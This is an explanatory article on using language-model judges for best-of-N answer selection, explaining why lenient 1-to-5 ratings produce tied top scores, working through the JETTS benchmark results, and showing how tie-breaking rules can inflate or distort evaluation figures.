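# Lenient single ratings and tied top scores when a language model picks the best answer

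## Choosing one answer out of several with a language-model judge

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, a procedure scores them, and the user receives only the top-ranked one. Engineers also call this reranking. A second language model can do the scoring, but it often gives several answers the same high score, and then the scores alone are not enough to choose between them.

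### Why sample several answers and keep one

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. If the software picks at random according to those probabilities, two runs on the same prompt usually produce different answers, and on a hard question one may be right and the other wrong. The model that writes the answers is called the generator, and each answer is called a candidate.

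Generating more candidates raises the chance that at least one is good. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on competition mathematics problems. At least one attempt was right on 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts per problem, and on 98.44% with 10,000. Smaller numbers of attempts also help, but less than the model's average success rate would suggest. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that the same model's attempts at problems of this kind are right 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample.

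The user sees only one answer, so a person or program has to choose it. Iyengar writes the chance of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the selector picks a correct one given that it exists. Sampling more answers raises the first factor but does little for the second. When Brown and colleagues replaced perfect selection with majority voting or a learned scoring model, these methods missed nearly all the correct answers that extra sampling added, and the largest gain between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

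Best-of-N selection is widely used. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on a query, often use related techniques. The research group Stanford Scaling Intelligence built a system that writes ten candidate fixes for each reported software bug, each with its own test. The system narrows the ten to three using the test results as votes, and a separate selection stage chooses the final one.

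### Judges and reference labels

For code, running tests can do much of the choosing. For mathematics with a short final answer, a majority vote among the candidates takes little computation and is hard to beat. Most requests allow neither method. A letter of complaint, for example, can't be unit tested, and no two drafts of it will be similar enough to count as votes for the same answer.

A judge is a language model that assesses a language model's answers. It may be a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt or one trained for the job, and it may be the same model that generated the answers. The practice spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers with those of people. GPT-4 agreed with the human preference more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one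 another.

Testing whether a judge chooses well requires a reference label, which is a measure of answer quality from outside the judge. It can be a known solution to a mathematics problem, the result of running a program, or a human preference. Reference labels exist only for test prompts, because a judge would be unnecessary on live traffic if they were available there. They are not always more reliable than the judge's own opinion. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested judges on eight sets of prompts in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*. A program checked the answers on most of the mathematics and coding sets, but on one set of general instructions the label was GPT-4 Turbo's verdict on whether the answer was better than GPT-4 Turbo's own.

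### Two ways of asking

Suppose a shop's customer has asked how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the generator has drafted several replies. In a single rating, the judge sees one reply and no others:

> A customer asked how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Below is one reply. Rate it from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent). Give only the number.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two:

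> A customer asked how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Below are two replies, A and B. Which is better? Give only the letter.

Prompts used in practice are longer. They list what counts as quality (accuracy, level of detail, doing what was requested and nothing more), and many include an instruction to write a short assessment before the verdict. Rating scales vary. Zhou and colleagues used whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the sample prompt in the textbook-style *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses 1 to 10. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, worked mainly with 1 to 9. Pairwise prompts differ in whether they allow a draw. Zheng and colleagues let the judge declare one, while the prompt Zhou and colleagues printed forbids it.

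Single rating takes one judge call per candidate, so ten candidates need ten calls. Comparing every pair of N candidates takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for ten candidates. One call per pair is often not enough, because judges have a position bias, meaning that the verdict can depend on which answer comes first in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this by swapping the order of pairs of very similar answers, both from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Those models are old and the test was deliberately hard, but showing each pair in both orders remains a common precaution, which raises the total for ten candidates to 90 calls.

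| Candidates | Single ratings | Pairs, one order | Pairs, both orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 90 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 380 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 |

Zhou and colleagues turned the comparisons into a ranking with a round robin, in which every candidate is compared with every other. A candidate that won a pair in both orders got one point and its rival got none. If the verdict changed with the order, each got half a point. The candidate with the most points won. A sorting procedure would need fewer comparisons, but it relies on the judge's preferences being consistent, and Wang and colleagues point out that they may not be. For example, a judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

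A language model can also rank all the candidates in a single prompt. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o do this with six or seven answers at a time. Its accuracy was good, but the order of the answers affected the results more than when the model first compared them in pairs. Single rating and pairwise comparison remain the usual choices. The argument for the extra work of comparing pairs goes back to Zheng and colleagues, who raised the concern in 2023 that a judge that sees one answer at a time may miss small differences between two good ones.

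### Three yardsticks

A figure such as "the selected answers were right 70% of the time" means little by itself. If the generator's answers are right 70% of the time without any selection, the judge has not improved accuracy. Three comparisons help interpret the figure.

The greedy answer is what the generator writes when the software takes the most probable token at every step. It requires generating only one answer and no judging, so a judge is not worth running if its picks are no better than the greedy answer. Zhou and colleagues put one greedy answer and nine sampled ones in each set of ten because greedy answers are often better than sampled ones.

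A random pick selects each of the N candidates with equal probability, so its average score is the candidates' mean quality. The greedy answer is often better than that mean, so a judge's pick can be better than a random one and still worse than the greedy answer.

The oracle is an imagined selector that always takes the best candidate by the reference label. Nobody can deploy one, but it sets a ceiling on what any judge could achieve with those candidates. If none of the candidates is good, the oracle's choice isn't good either. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, used this ceiling to see where groups of cooperating models go wrong on medical questions. They counted a question as solvable if at least one of the initial answers was correct. The final answers of their multi-answer systems fell 13 to 14 percentage points short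 of the ceiling because the systems reported wrong answers when correct ones were available.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives a small example in which four candidate answers to one prompt have reference labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The oracle picks the first and gets 0.90, while a random pick gets about 0.74 on average. A judge can therefore improve on chance by at most about 0.16, and only by recognising the first answer as the best.

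### How a score comes out of a model

When a judge model rates an answer, it generates the score as a token, like any other text. The model might put a probability of 0.70 on "5", 0.25 on "4" and 0.05 on "3", and software that takes the most probable token records a 5. A second answer with 0.55 on "5" and 0.45 on "4" also gets a 5, so the two answers tie even though their probabilities differ.

A reward model is usually a language model too, but its makers have replaced the part that predicts tokens with a small component that outputs one real number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) gives the usual form as r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the list of numbers the network uses to represent the prompt x together with the answer y, and η is a list of learned weights. The model might give one answer 2.317 and another 2.294. The ranking may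 be wrong, but two different answers will almost never get exactly the same number. A judge with only five possible scores, however, must give at least two of ten candidates the same score, though not necessarily the highest one.

### When the highest score is not unique

A judge that rates the same four candidates, with labels 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, one at a time on a scale of 1 to 5 might give them 5, 5, 5 and 4. These ratings are defensible, since the worst answer has the lowest score and no answer scores above a better one. But they are nearly useless for choosing the best answer, because three candidates share the highest score. This is called a top tie, and those three candidates are the tied set. Choosing the highest-scored answer could therefore yield a label of 0.90, 0.70 or 0.69.

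When candidates tie for the top score, something outside the judge has to choose among them. If the software draws at random from the tied set, the expected result is 0.76, against 0.74 for a random pick from all four. If it takes the first candidate with the highest score, the result depends on the order of the list. Researchers also differ in how they treat ties when they grade a judge. Landesberg breaks them at random. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for research agents, counts a selection as correct only if the right candidate scores strictly higher than every other, so a judge that gave both the right candidate and a rival a 5 would fail.

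Sampling more candidates does not solve the problem. Iyengar proves a formula for the success rate when scores take only a few values and a random draw breaks ties. The formula multiplies the probability that a given score is the highest among the N candidates by the share of answers with that score that are correct, then adds up these products over all scores. Suppose 60% of the generator's answers to a prompt would get a 5, and half of those are correct. The chance that at least one of four candidates gets a 5 is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%; with ten candidates it is above 99.9%. From then on, the system draws at random from the answers rated 5, so its success rate settles at one half however many more candidates it samples. The oracle's success rate would keep rising towards 100%.

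Ties for the top score are common enough to matter in practice. Zhou and colleagues found that judges rating ten answers one at a time often gave a large share of them a 4 or a 5. The remaining questions are why judges give so many answers the same high score, and how much the ties harm someone who has to use one of the answers.

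## What happened when judges rated ten answers one at a time

The evidence that judges give many answers a 4 or a 5 comes from JETTS (Judge Evaluation for Test-Time Scaling), a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research released in April 2025. Test-time scaling means spending extra computation when a model answers rather than during training. JETTS tests judges on three forms of it, which are best-of-N selection, steering an answer while the generator writes it, and writing criticism for the generator to act on. The results on ties come from best-of-N selection.

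### Ten answers to each prompt

The prompts come from eight existing datasets, 5,941 prompts in all.

| Dataset | Prompts | Kind of task | Source of the reference label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8k | 1,319 | School mathematics | Program checks the final answer |
| MATH (hardest level) | 1,324 | Competition mathematics | Program checks the final answer |
| CHAMP | 270 | Competition mathematics | GPT-4o compares the final answer with the solution |
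| HumanEval+ | 164 | Short programs | Software tests |
| MBPP+ | 378 | Short programs | Software tests |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | Programs that use many libraries | Software tests |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | General requests | GPT-4 Turbo compares the answer with its own |
| IFEval | 541 | Requests with checkable conditions, such as a minimum length | Program checks the conditions |

Four general-purpose generators answered all eight datasets: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 32 and 72 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size.) Two mathematics models also answered the mathematics datasets, and two coding models answered the programming datasets, making 44 combinations of generator and dataset.

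Each set of ten held the greedy answer and nine sampled ones. The sampling was fairly loose, because the software drew each token according to the model's probabilities and excluded only the least likely tokens, which together make up about 5% of the probability. Zhou and colleagues generated and marked these answers once and stored them, so every judge chose from the same ten. Zhou, Xu and colleagues offer the answers and marks as a free download on *JETTS*, the page for the benchmark's software package, so anyone can put another judge through the same test.

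Six of the benchmark's ten judges can rate a single answer, and the other four only compare pairs. Three of the six are versions of Salesforce's own SFR-Judge, with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. Two are versions of Prometheus 2, one with 7 billion parameters and a larger one labelled 8x7B, both trained on text written by GPT-4. The sixth is Themis, which has 8 billion parameters and can't compare pairs. For comparison, the researchers also gave the SFR-Judge prompts to an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B that hadn't been trained as a judge.

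All of these judges are adapted from Llama 3 and 3.1, Mistral NeMo and earlier Mistral models, which are open models from 2024 or shortly before. The judges are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A current judge might tie less often or choose better, but the JETTS results can't show whether it would. Outsiders can rerun Prometheus and Themis, but not SFR-Judge, because company policy prevented Zhou and colleagues from releasing its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

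### A plain prompt and an additive one

Each judge rated every answer under two prompts, both of which require a whole-number score from 1 to 5. Both versions written for SFR-Judge also require written feedback before the score. The other judges received the same content in the layout their makers recommend.

The plain prompt gives only general guidance. The judge should look first at whether the answer follows the instruction precisely, then at its helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness, and should ignore length for its own sake. The prompt doesn't describe what a 3 is, or what an answer needs to get a 5 instead of a 4. The paper calls this the Likert prompt, after the numbered scales used in questionnaires.

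The additive prompt has a scoring guide under which an answer earns one point for each of five criteria:

1. It is relevant and gives some information, even if it is incomplete or partly off the subject.
2. It deals with a substantial part of the question, though it may not resolve it.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
4. It is direct, comprehensive and well organised, and clearly written as an AI assistant would write it, with at most slight room for improvement.
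5. It fits the question impeccably, shows expert knowledge and contains nothing superfluous.

The scoring guide suits conversation better than mathematics, because none of its five criteria explicitly covers whether the final answer is correct. A tidy solution with an error in its last line is relevant, covers most of the problem and is well organised, so a generous judge could give it four points. A correct solution with a little padding might also get four. The two could therefore tie, even though needing a reason for each point should spread the scores out.

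### Many high scores, and large tied sets

The judges were lenient under both prompts, and Zhou and colleagues report that the most lenient consistently rated all ten answers equally high.

Answers tie when they share the top score, whether that score is high or low. If one answer gets a 5 and the other nine get a 4, all ten scores are high, but the judge has made a clear choice. If six get a 5 and four get a 4, six answers tie for the top. A harsh judge can also produce a top tie, for instance by giving three answers a 3 and the rest a 2.

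Leniency still makes ties for the top score very likely. Suppose a judge uses only 4 and 5, and gives each answer a 5 with probability q, independently of the others. The judge makes a clear choice only when exactly one of the ten answers gets a 5, which happens with probability 10q(1 − q)⁹. That probability peaks at 39%, when q is 0.1. When q is 0.5, it is about 1%, and about five answers tie for the top score on average. Real scores for the same prompt are not independent, since an easy question tends to raise all ten together, but a judge that uses only two scores still can't often single out one answer from ten.

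The paper's plots show that most judges put a large fraction of the ten answers in the tied set in all three fields (mathematics, programming and general instructions), and the additive prompt did little to change this. But under that prompt, the two Prometheus judges consistently had smaller tied sets than the others.

Ties also occur on other benchmarks and in sets of other sizes. In work on a method they call LLM-as-a-Verifier, Kwok, Li and colleagues report that coarse judge scores produced ties in 27% of cases on Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents that work through a computer's command line. In those cases, the scores did not distinguish one agent's record of its work from another's.

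To measure how ties affect the final choice, Zhou and colleagues computed the worst, average and best label among the answers tied for the top score. If three of ten answers tie for the top score and their labels are 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means correct, the worst is 0, the average is 2/3 and the best is 1. Averaging each of these over a dataset gives a lower end, a middle and an upper end for the judge. The researchers show the two ends only in plots and describe the range as running "from extremely poor to near oracle", but a judge would reach either end only with the unluckiest or luckiest pick on every prompt. The middle figure is the expected result of picking at random from the tied answers. It is the right measure of how well a judge selects, and all the percentages and averages in the rest of this section are of this kind.

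### Normalized helpfulness, worked through

Raw percentages are hard to compare across the 44 combinations. One generator's greedy answers are right 19% of the time on its dataset, while another's are right 96% of the time and leave almost nothing to gain. Zhou and colleagues therefore report normalized helpfulness, which is the judge's gain over the greedy answer as a share of the largest gain possible:

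> normalized helpfulness = (judge − greedy) / (oracle − greedy)

All three terms are average results over the dataset. A judge scores 1 if it chooses as well as the oracle and 0 if its picks are only as good as the greedy answers, which don't require a judge. A negative score means its picks are worse than the greedy answers.

Take DeepSeek-Math 7B, an older mathematics model, on the MATH problems. Its greedy answers are right 18.66% of the time and a random pick from the ten is right 17.04% of the time. The oracle is right 47.21% of the time, so the largest possible gain over the greedy answer is 28.55 percentage points. With the plain prompt, the picks of SFR-Judge 70B are right 24.87% of the time:

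> (24.87 − 18.66) / (47.21 − 18.66) = 6.21 / 28.55 ≈ 0.22

With the additive prompt the figure is 22.45%:

> (22.45 − 18.66) / (47.21 − 18.66) = 3.79 / 28.55 ≈ 0.13

Of the 1,324 problems, 625 have at least one correct answer among the ten, and the greedy answer is correct on 247. With the plain prompt, SFR-Judge 70B raises the expected number of correct answers to about 329, a gain of 82 out of a possible 378. On almost 300 problems, the user would still have received a wrong answer even though a correct one was available.

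| Way of choosing | Right, plain prompt | Helpfulness | Right, additive prompt | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 24.87% | 0.22 | 22.45% | 0.13 |
| Prometheus 7B | 17.22% | −0.05 | 18.35% | −0.01 |
| Themis 8B | 16.33% | −0.08 | 16.46% | −0.08 |
| Random pick | 17.04% | −0.06 | 17.04% | −0.06 |
| Greedy answer | 18.66% | 0 | 18.66% | 0 |
| Oracle | 47.21% | 1 | 47.21% | 1 |

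With the plain prompt, Prometheus 7B picks a correct answer on about 228 problems, barely more than the roughly 226 expected from random picks. Using it would have required nine extra answers per problem and 13,240 judge calls, and would have given 19 fewer correct answers than taking the greedy answer each time.

A result this close to random can happen in two ways. The judge may have given nearly every answer the same score, so that choosing at random among the answers tied for the top score was almost the same as choosing at random among all ten. Or it may have given different scores that had little to do with which answers were right. The average alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

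The helpfulness measure can mislead because zero stands for the greedy answer, which is sometimes worse than a random pick. For Qwen 2.5 32B on HumanEval+, the greedy answers pass 81.10% of the time and a random pick passes 82.56%, which gives the random pick a helpfulness of 0.12. SFR-Judge 12B with the plain prompt reached 82.53%, so its helpfulness is also 0.12, even though it did no better than chance. The dataset has only 164 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little.

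Second, the measure can fall far below −1 when the oracle is only slightly better than the greedy answers. On GSM8k, the greedy answers of the Qwen 2.5 mathematics model are right 95.15% of the time and the oracle 97.88%, a gap of 2.73 points. A random pick is right 91.65% of the time, only 3.5 points below the greedy answer, but it scores −1.28. A few combinations like this one pull the averages down considerably.

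### Averages over all the datasets

The table below shows normalized helpfulness averaged over all 44 combinations. Zhou and colleagues print an overall average only for each judge's best way of working. The other averages are calculated from their published percentages. The same calculation reproduces the printed averages for Themis and the two Prometheus judges. The last column counts the combinations in which the judge's picks were better than the greedy answers.

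| Judge | Plain prompt | Additive prompt | Better than greedy, plain prompt (of 44) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.050 | −0.006 | 30 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | −0.022 | −0.046 | 26 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | −0.037 | −0.054 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not trained as a judge | −0.063 | −0.091 | 21 |
| Prometheus 8x7B | −0.101 | −0.079 | 14 |
| Prometheus 7B | −0.107 | −0.145 | 15 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | −0.155 | 9 |

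Every judge did better than a random pick, which averages −0.193, so their single ratings carried some information about quality. But it was rarely enough to justify the sampling, because only one judge, with one of the two prompts, did better on average than the greedy answer, and its gain was a twentieth of the oracle's.

Loose sampling lowers the Qwen mathematics model's accuracy on the MATH problems by about 11 points, from 66.39% for greedy answers to 55.28% for a random pick. Selecting answers with SFR-Judge 70B and the plain prompt raised accuracy to 67.78%, which is 12.5 points better than a random pick but only 1.4 points better than greedy answers.

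Training a model as a judge did not guarantee better picks. Llama 3.1 8B, without such training, had a higher average than Themis, which is built on a Llama model of the same size, and the 7B Prometheus with either prompt. Six of the seven averages were lower with the additive prompt than with the plain one, though most of the differences are too small to mean much. Zhou and colleagues describe the two prompts as performing about equally. They also found that the judges usually chose better when they compared the same answers in pairs.

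Results also varied with the kind of task. Averaged over the six trained judges, single ratings beat the greedy answer on only one of the eight datasets, AlpacaEval, under both prompts. With the plain prompt, the average was about 0.08 on AlpacaEval and between −0.04 and −0.14 on the other seven datasets, with HumanEval+ the lowest. AlpacaEval is also the dataset whose reference label is GPT-4 Turbo's opinion, so the clearest success of single ratings was in language models agreeing with another language model. The judges did worse where a program or a set of tests decided what was right.

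### Fewer ties without better choices

Large tied sets were not the whole problem, since judges with smaller ones did not always choose better. Under the additive prompt, the two Prometheus judges had fewer answers in the tied set than the other judges did. But with that prompt, both had a lower average than all three versions of SFR-Judge, which put far more answers in the tied set, and Prometheus 7B was ahead of only Themis.

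That comparison is between judges. Measured against Prometheus's own plain ratings, the additive prompt had mixed results. The larger Prometheus improved slightly on average, from −0.101 to −0.079, and the smaller one got worse, from −0.107 to −0.145. On the DeepSeek-Math example the smaller one improved from 17.22% to 18.35%, still below the greedy answer. The smaller model's largest fall in accuracy came with the Qwen mathematics model on the MATH problems, from 55.81% with the plain prompt to 50.09% with the additive one. A random pick gets 55.28% there, so the judge's scores with the additive prompt favoured wrong answers.

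A judge can produce fewer ties without choosing better answers. For example, suppose five of ten answers to a problem are correct. If one judge gives all ten a 5, a random draw among them is right half the time. A second judge avoids a tie for the top score by giving a 5 only to the answer with the neatest headings and a 4 to the rest. If neat headings are equally common among right and wrong answers, the chosen answer is still right only half the time. If the generator writes neater headings when it is wrong, the second judge does worse than the first. A random draw from a large tied set at least prevents a judge's mistaken preferences from deciding the outcome.

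Zhou and colleagues suggest that something like this happened, and that Prometheus may have been scoring surface features. They did not test this explanation directly for Prometheus, but another part of their study offers some support. In that part, judges rated one answer at a time and wrote critiques for the generator to use. The researchers read more than 100 of these critiques and found that judges repeatedly praised wrong answers for being clear and easy to follow, and marked down correct answers for minor style issues.

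In one of their examples, the task is to count how many squares in a 5×5 grid, from 1×1 to 5×5, contain the centre square. The right answer is 19. The generator answered 14, in neatly headed steps, and SFR-Judge 70B, which has the best record in the table above, wrote that the count was accurate. In another example, the same judge accepted that a trigonometry solution was correct but criticised it for having unnecessary steps. Such a judge could avoid ties altogether by giving the neat wrong answer a 5 and the wordy right one a 4, but this would leave the user worse off than a tie.

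## How to read the range between the worst and the best way of breaking ties

Zhou and colleagues plotted a range for each judge, and the upper end assumes that the best answer is picked from every tied set. The upper end can be close to the oracle even when the judge's scores contain no information about quality, so a high value doesn't show that the judge is good.

### Minimum, average and maximum

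The lower end of the range uses the lowest label in each tied set, the upper end uses the highest, and the average falls in between. If only one candidate has the top score, all three figures equal its label.

Here is a made-up dataset of four prompts, with the averages over all of them in the last row. Prompt A is the JETTS example of three tied answers:

| Prompt | Labels in the tied set | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
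| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| All four | | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

When every label is either right or wrong, the maximum is the share of prompts with at least one right answer in the tied set, and the minimum is the share whose tied answers are all right. The gap between them is the share of prompts whose tied set contains both right and wrong answers. Here that is half of the prompts (A and D), so the gap is 0.50.

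Adding an answer to a tied set can raise the maximum but never lower it, and can lower the minimum but never raise it. If a judge becomes more lenient and ties more answers with those it already rated highest, its range can widen even if it is no better at telling good answers from bad ones, so the maximum is a poor way to compare judges.

### When every answer ties

Suppose a judge gives every candidate the same score on every prompt. All the candidates then tie for the top score, so the maximum equals the oracle's result, which is the highest any judge could reach, even though this judge is useless. The average equals the average result of picking at random, and the minimum is the share of prompts on which every candidate is right.

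With ten independent answers to each prompt, each right half the time, the figures are:

- minimum: 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%
- average: 50%
- maximum: 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%

The real range is narrower, because when one answer to a hard problem is wrong, the others tend to be wrong too. A judge that tied all ten of Llama 3.1 70B's answers to every MATH problem in JETTS would have an average of 42.07% and a maximum of 68.35%. Given those two figures, its minimum could be no higher than about 39%.

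The maximum is more useful alongside the average. Together they could show, for example, why Prometheus 7B did barely better than a random pick on DeepSeek-Math's answers to the MATH problems. A maximum near the oracle's 47% would mean that the judge left most of the right answers in large ties for the top score, so it hardly narrowed the choice. A maximum near 17% would mean that it usually made a clear choice but did no better than chance. A finer rating scale might help in the first case, if the judge can tell the answers apart but the scale is too coarse to show it, whereas in the second case the judge already separates the answers but does it badly.

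### Random draws average out

The swing that Zhou and colleagues describe, from extremely poor to near oracle, can happen on a single prompt. If one right and one wrong answer tie, a random draw scores either 0 or 1. Over a whole dataset, random draws would not produce such a swing because lucky and unlucky picks largely cancel out. Only the worst and best possible tie-breaking rules would, and applying them requires the correct labels.

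The size of the remaining swing is easy to calculate. If a fraction a of the tied answers to a prompt is right, a random pick has an expected label of a and a variance of a(1 − a), which is never more than 1/4. With independent draws for n prompts, the variance of the overall result is the sum of these variances divided by n², so it is at most 1/(4n). Taking the square root gives

> standard deviation ≤ 0.5 / √n

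About two thirds of random runs fall within one standard deviation of the expected result, and about 95% within two. For the JETTS datasets the upper limits are:

| Dataset | Prompts | Largest possible standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 1,324 | 1.4 points |
| GSM8k | 1,319 | 1.4 points |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | 1.5 points |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 1.8 points |
| IFEval | 541 | 2.1 points |
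| MBPP+ | 378 | 2.6 points |
| CHAMP | 270 | 3.0 points |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 3.9 points |

A dataset's standard deviation reaches its limit only if exactly half the answers in every tied set are right. Prompts whose tied answers are all right or all wrong add nothing to the variance. For the judge that ties all ten of Llama 70B's answers to every MATH problem, the standard deviation is at most 1.1 points, because on nearly a third of the problems none of the ten answers is right. The worst and best ways of breaking ties give that judge scores at least 29 points apart, but almost every run that breaks ties at random would score within about 3 points of 42%.

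Breaking ties at random has practically no chance of reaching either end of the range. If each of 1,324 problems had ten tied answers, five of them right, random draws would match the oracle only by picking a right answer every time, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10³⁹⁸.

An experiment with recommender systems, which rank items such as products for a user, bears this out. In *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 30,000 lists, each made up of one product that a shopper had reviewed and 30 others, and ranked the products by a crude score that produced ties in every list. They measured the results with NDCG@10, which here is 1 if the reviewed product comes first, less if it comes lower in the top ten, and 0 if it is outside the top ten. Over 100 random reorderings of the tied products, NDCG@10 averaged 0.1694, with a standard deviation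 of 0.0012. The formula above also applies to measures that take values between 0 and 1, and for 30,000 lists it limits the standard deviation to at most 0.0029.

Random tie-breaking can still distort a comparison on a small dataset. If a tester runs two judges once each on HumanEval+ and breaks the ties separately, the random draws alone can give the difference between their results a standard deviation of up to 5.5 points. Normalized helpfulness can also make a small swing look large when the oracle is only slightly better than the greedy answers. For the Qwen mathematics model on GSM8k, random draws have a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points, but this is about 0.25 on the normalized helpfulness scale.

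Calculating the exact average over each tied set, as Zhou and colleagues did, removes this noise. The uncertainty from having only 164 problems remains, since another 164 might have been easier or harder.

### Fixed rules can come close to the ends

A fixed rule can favour the same kind of answer on every prompt, so the gains and losses from ties may not average out as they do with random draws. Guo and colleagues also scored their 30,000 lists with a common sorting method that leaves tied items in their original order. The right product was first in every list before sorting, so it won all its ties. The result was 0.8474, five times the average for random tie-breaking, although the scores being sorted were identical.

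This error has affected published research. *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?* (Ma and Cheng, 2026) examined systems that recommend items to groups of people. Researchers test such a system by hiding one item that the group chose and checking how high the system ranks it. The test software for several recent systems put the hidden item first in the list, where it tended to win ties. On one dataset, the system DHMAE appeared to rank the hidden item first in 97.8% of cases, compared with an expected 0.02% under random tie-breaking. An average of 5,524 items, about three quarters of the candidates, shared the top score.

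Ma and Cheng traced the ties to an extra training step that squeezed every score into the range from 0 to 1, where different raw scores can round to the same number. After they removed this step and averaged over the remaining ties, the recent systems no longer had a clear and consistent advantage over older ones.

The same mistake is possible when testing a language-model judge. Suppose each test prompt comes with one answer known to be good and several weaker ones, stored in that order. Software that keeps the first of several equal scores will produce a result close to the maximum. In live use, nobody knows which answer to put first, so the result would be much closer to the average.

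### Harmless and costly ties

A tie is harmless when the tied answers are equally good, which is common on easy prompts. Llama 70B's answers to the school mathematics problems in GSM8k are right 95.11% of the time on average, and the oracle's figure is 98.48%. Together, these figures imply that all ten answers are right on at least 64% of the problems. On those problems, a judge that gives all ten answers the same score has made no mistake, and any tie-breaking rule picks a correct answer.

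When all the tied answers are wrong, the user gets a wrong answer however the tie is broken. Sometimes this happens because the generator wrote no right answer. In other cases, the judge scored a right answer below the tied ones. Tie-breaking rules can't correct this ranking error, because the right answer is outside the tied set.

Ties are costly when the tied set is mixed. The maximum makes it possible to separate this cost from that of ranking errors:

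> oracle − average = (oracle − maximum) + (maximum − average)

The first bracket is the loss from leaving the best answer out of the tied set, and the second is the loss from picking at random from that set.

In the earlier example, the judge rates four answers with labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 as 5, 5, 5 and 4. The best answer is in the tied set, so the whole loss of 0.14 comes from the tie. If the judge rates them 4, 5, 5 and 5 instead, the highest label in the tied set is 0.70 and the average is 0.69, so the tie accounts for only 0.01 of the loss and the ranking error for 0.20. Three answers tie in both cases, so the number of tied answers is a poor guide to how much loss they cause.

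The second bracket is also the most that a better tie-breaking rule could gain, and only a rule that always picked the best tied answer would gain all of it. For a judge that ties everything, the first bracket is zero and the second is the whole loss. The tie-breaking rule alone then determines which answer is picked, so the zero does not show that the judge is nearly perfect or needs only a small correction.

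### Why more candidates may not help

In a large pool, the success rate approaches the share of top-scored answers that are right. That share depends on how often the judge gives its top score to right and to wrong answers. Suppose 40% of a generator's answers to a prompt are right, and the judge gives its top score to 95% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 38 right ones and 45 wrong ones get the top score, so a random pick among them is right about 46% of the time (38/83).

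If the judge gave the top score to only 20% of the wrong answers, the group would have 38 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and the pick would be right 76% of the time. The table compares these two judges with a much harsher one, which gives its top score to 19% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones. Its figures apply when answers are independent and each judge gives all the remaining answers the same lower score.

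| Candidates | At least one is right | 95% of right, 75% of wrong | 95% of right, 20% of wrong | 19% of right, 4% of wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 45% | 58% | 44% |
| 4 | 87% | 46% | 72% | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 46% | 76% | 62% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 46% | 76% | 76% |

The most lenient judge reaches its limit by the fourth candidate. The harshest judge is still improving at ten candidates, because often none of the ten gets its top score. Its limit is 76%, the same as for the judge in the previous column, because both are 4.75 times as likely to give the top score to a right answer as to a wrong one.

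As the pool grows, the odds that the pick is right approach the generator's own odds multiplied by that ratio. Here the generator's odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 95/75 gives 0.84, or a 46% chance that the pick is right, and multiplying by 95/20 gives 3.17, or 76%. On a hard prompt, where only 5% of answers are right, the most lenient judge would raise that chance to just 6%.

*ROC-n-reroll* proves more generally, for judges with any number of scores, that the accuracy of best-of-N selection on a prompt depends exactly on the shape of the judge's ROC curve. This curve plots the share of right answers that score above each threshold against the share of wrong answers that do. For a judge with a few whole-number scores, the ratio above is the slope of the curve's first segment.

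With ten candidates, the most lenient judge's result ranges from about 0.3% under the worst way of breaking ties to 99% under the best, with an average of 46%. Adding candidates moves the maximum closer to 100% but leaves the average unchanged, so someone who looked only at the maximum would wrongly conclude that extra sampling was working.

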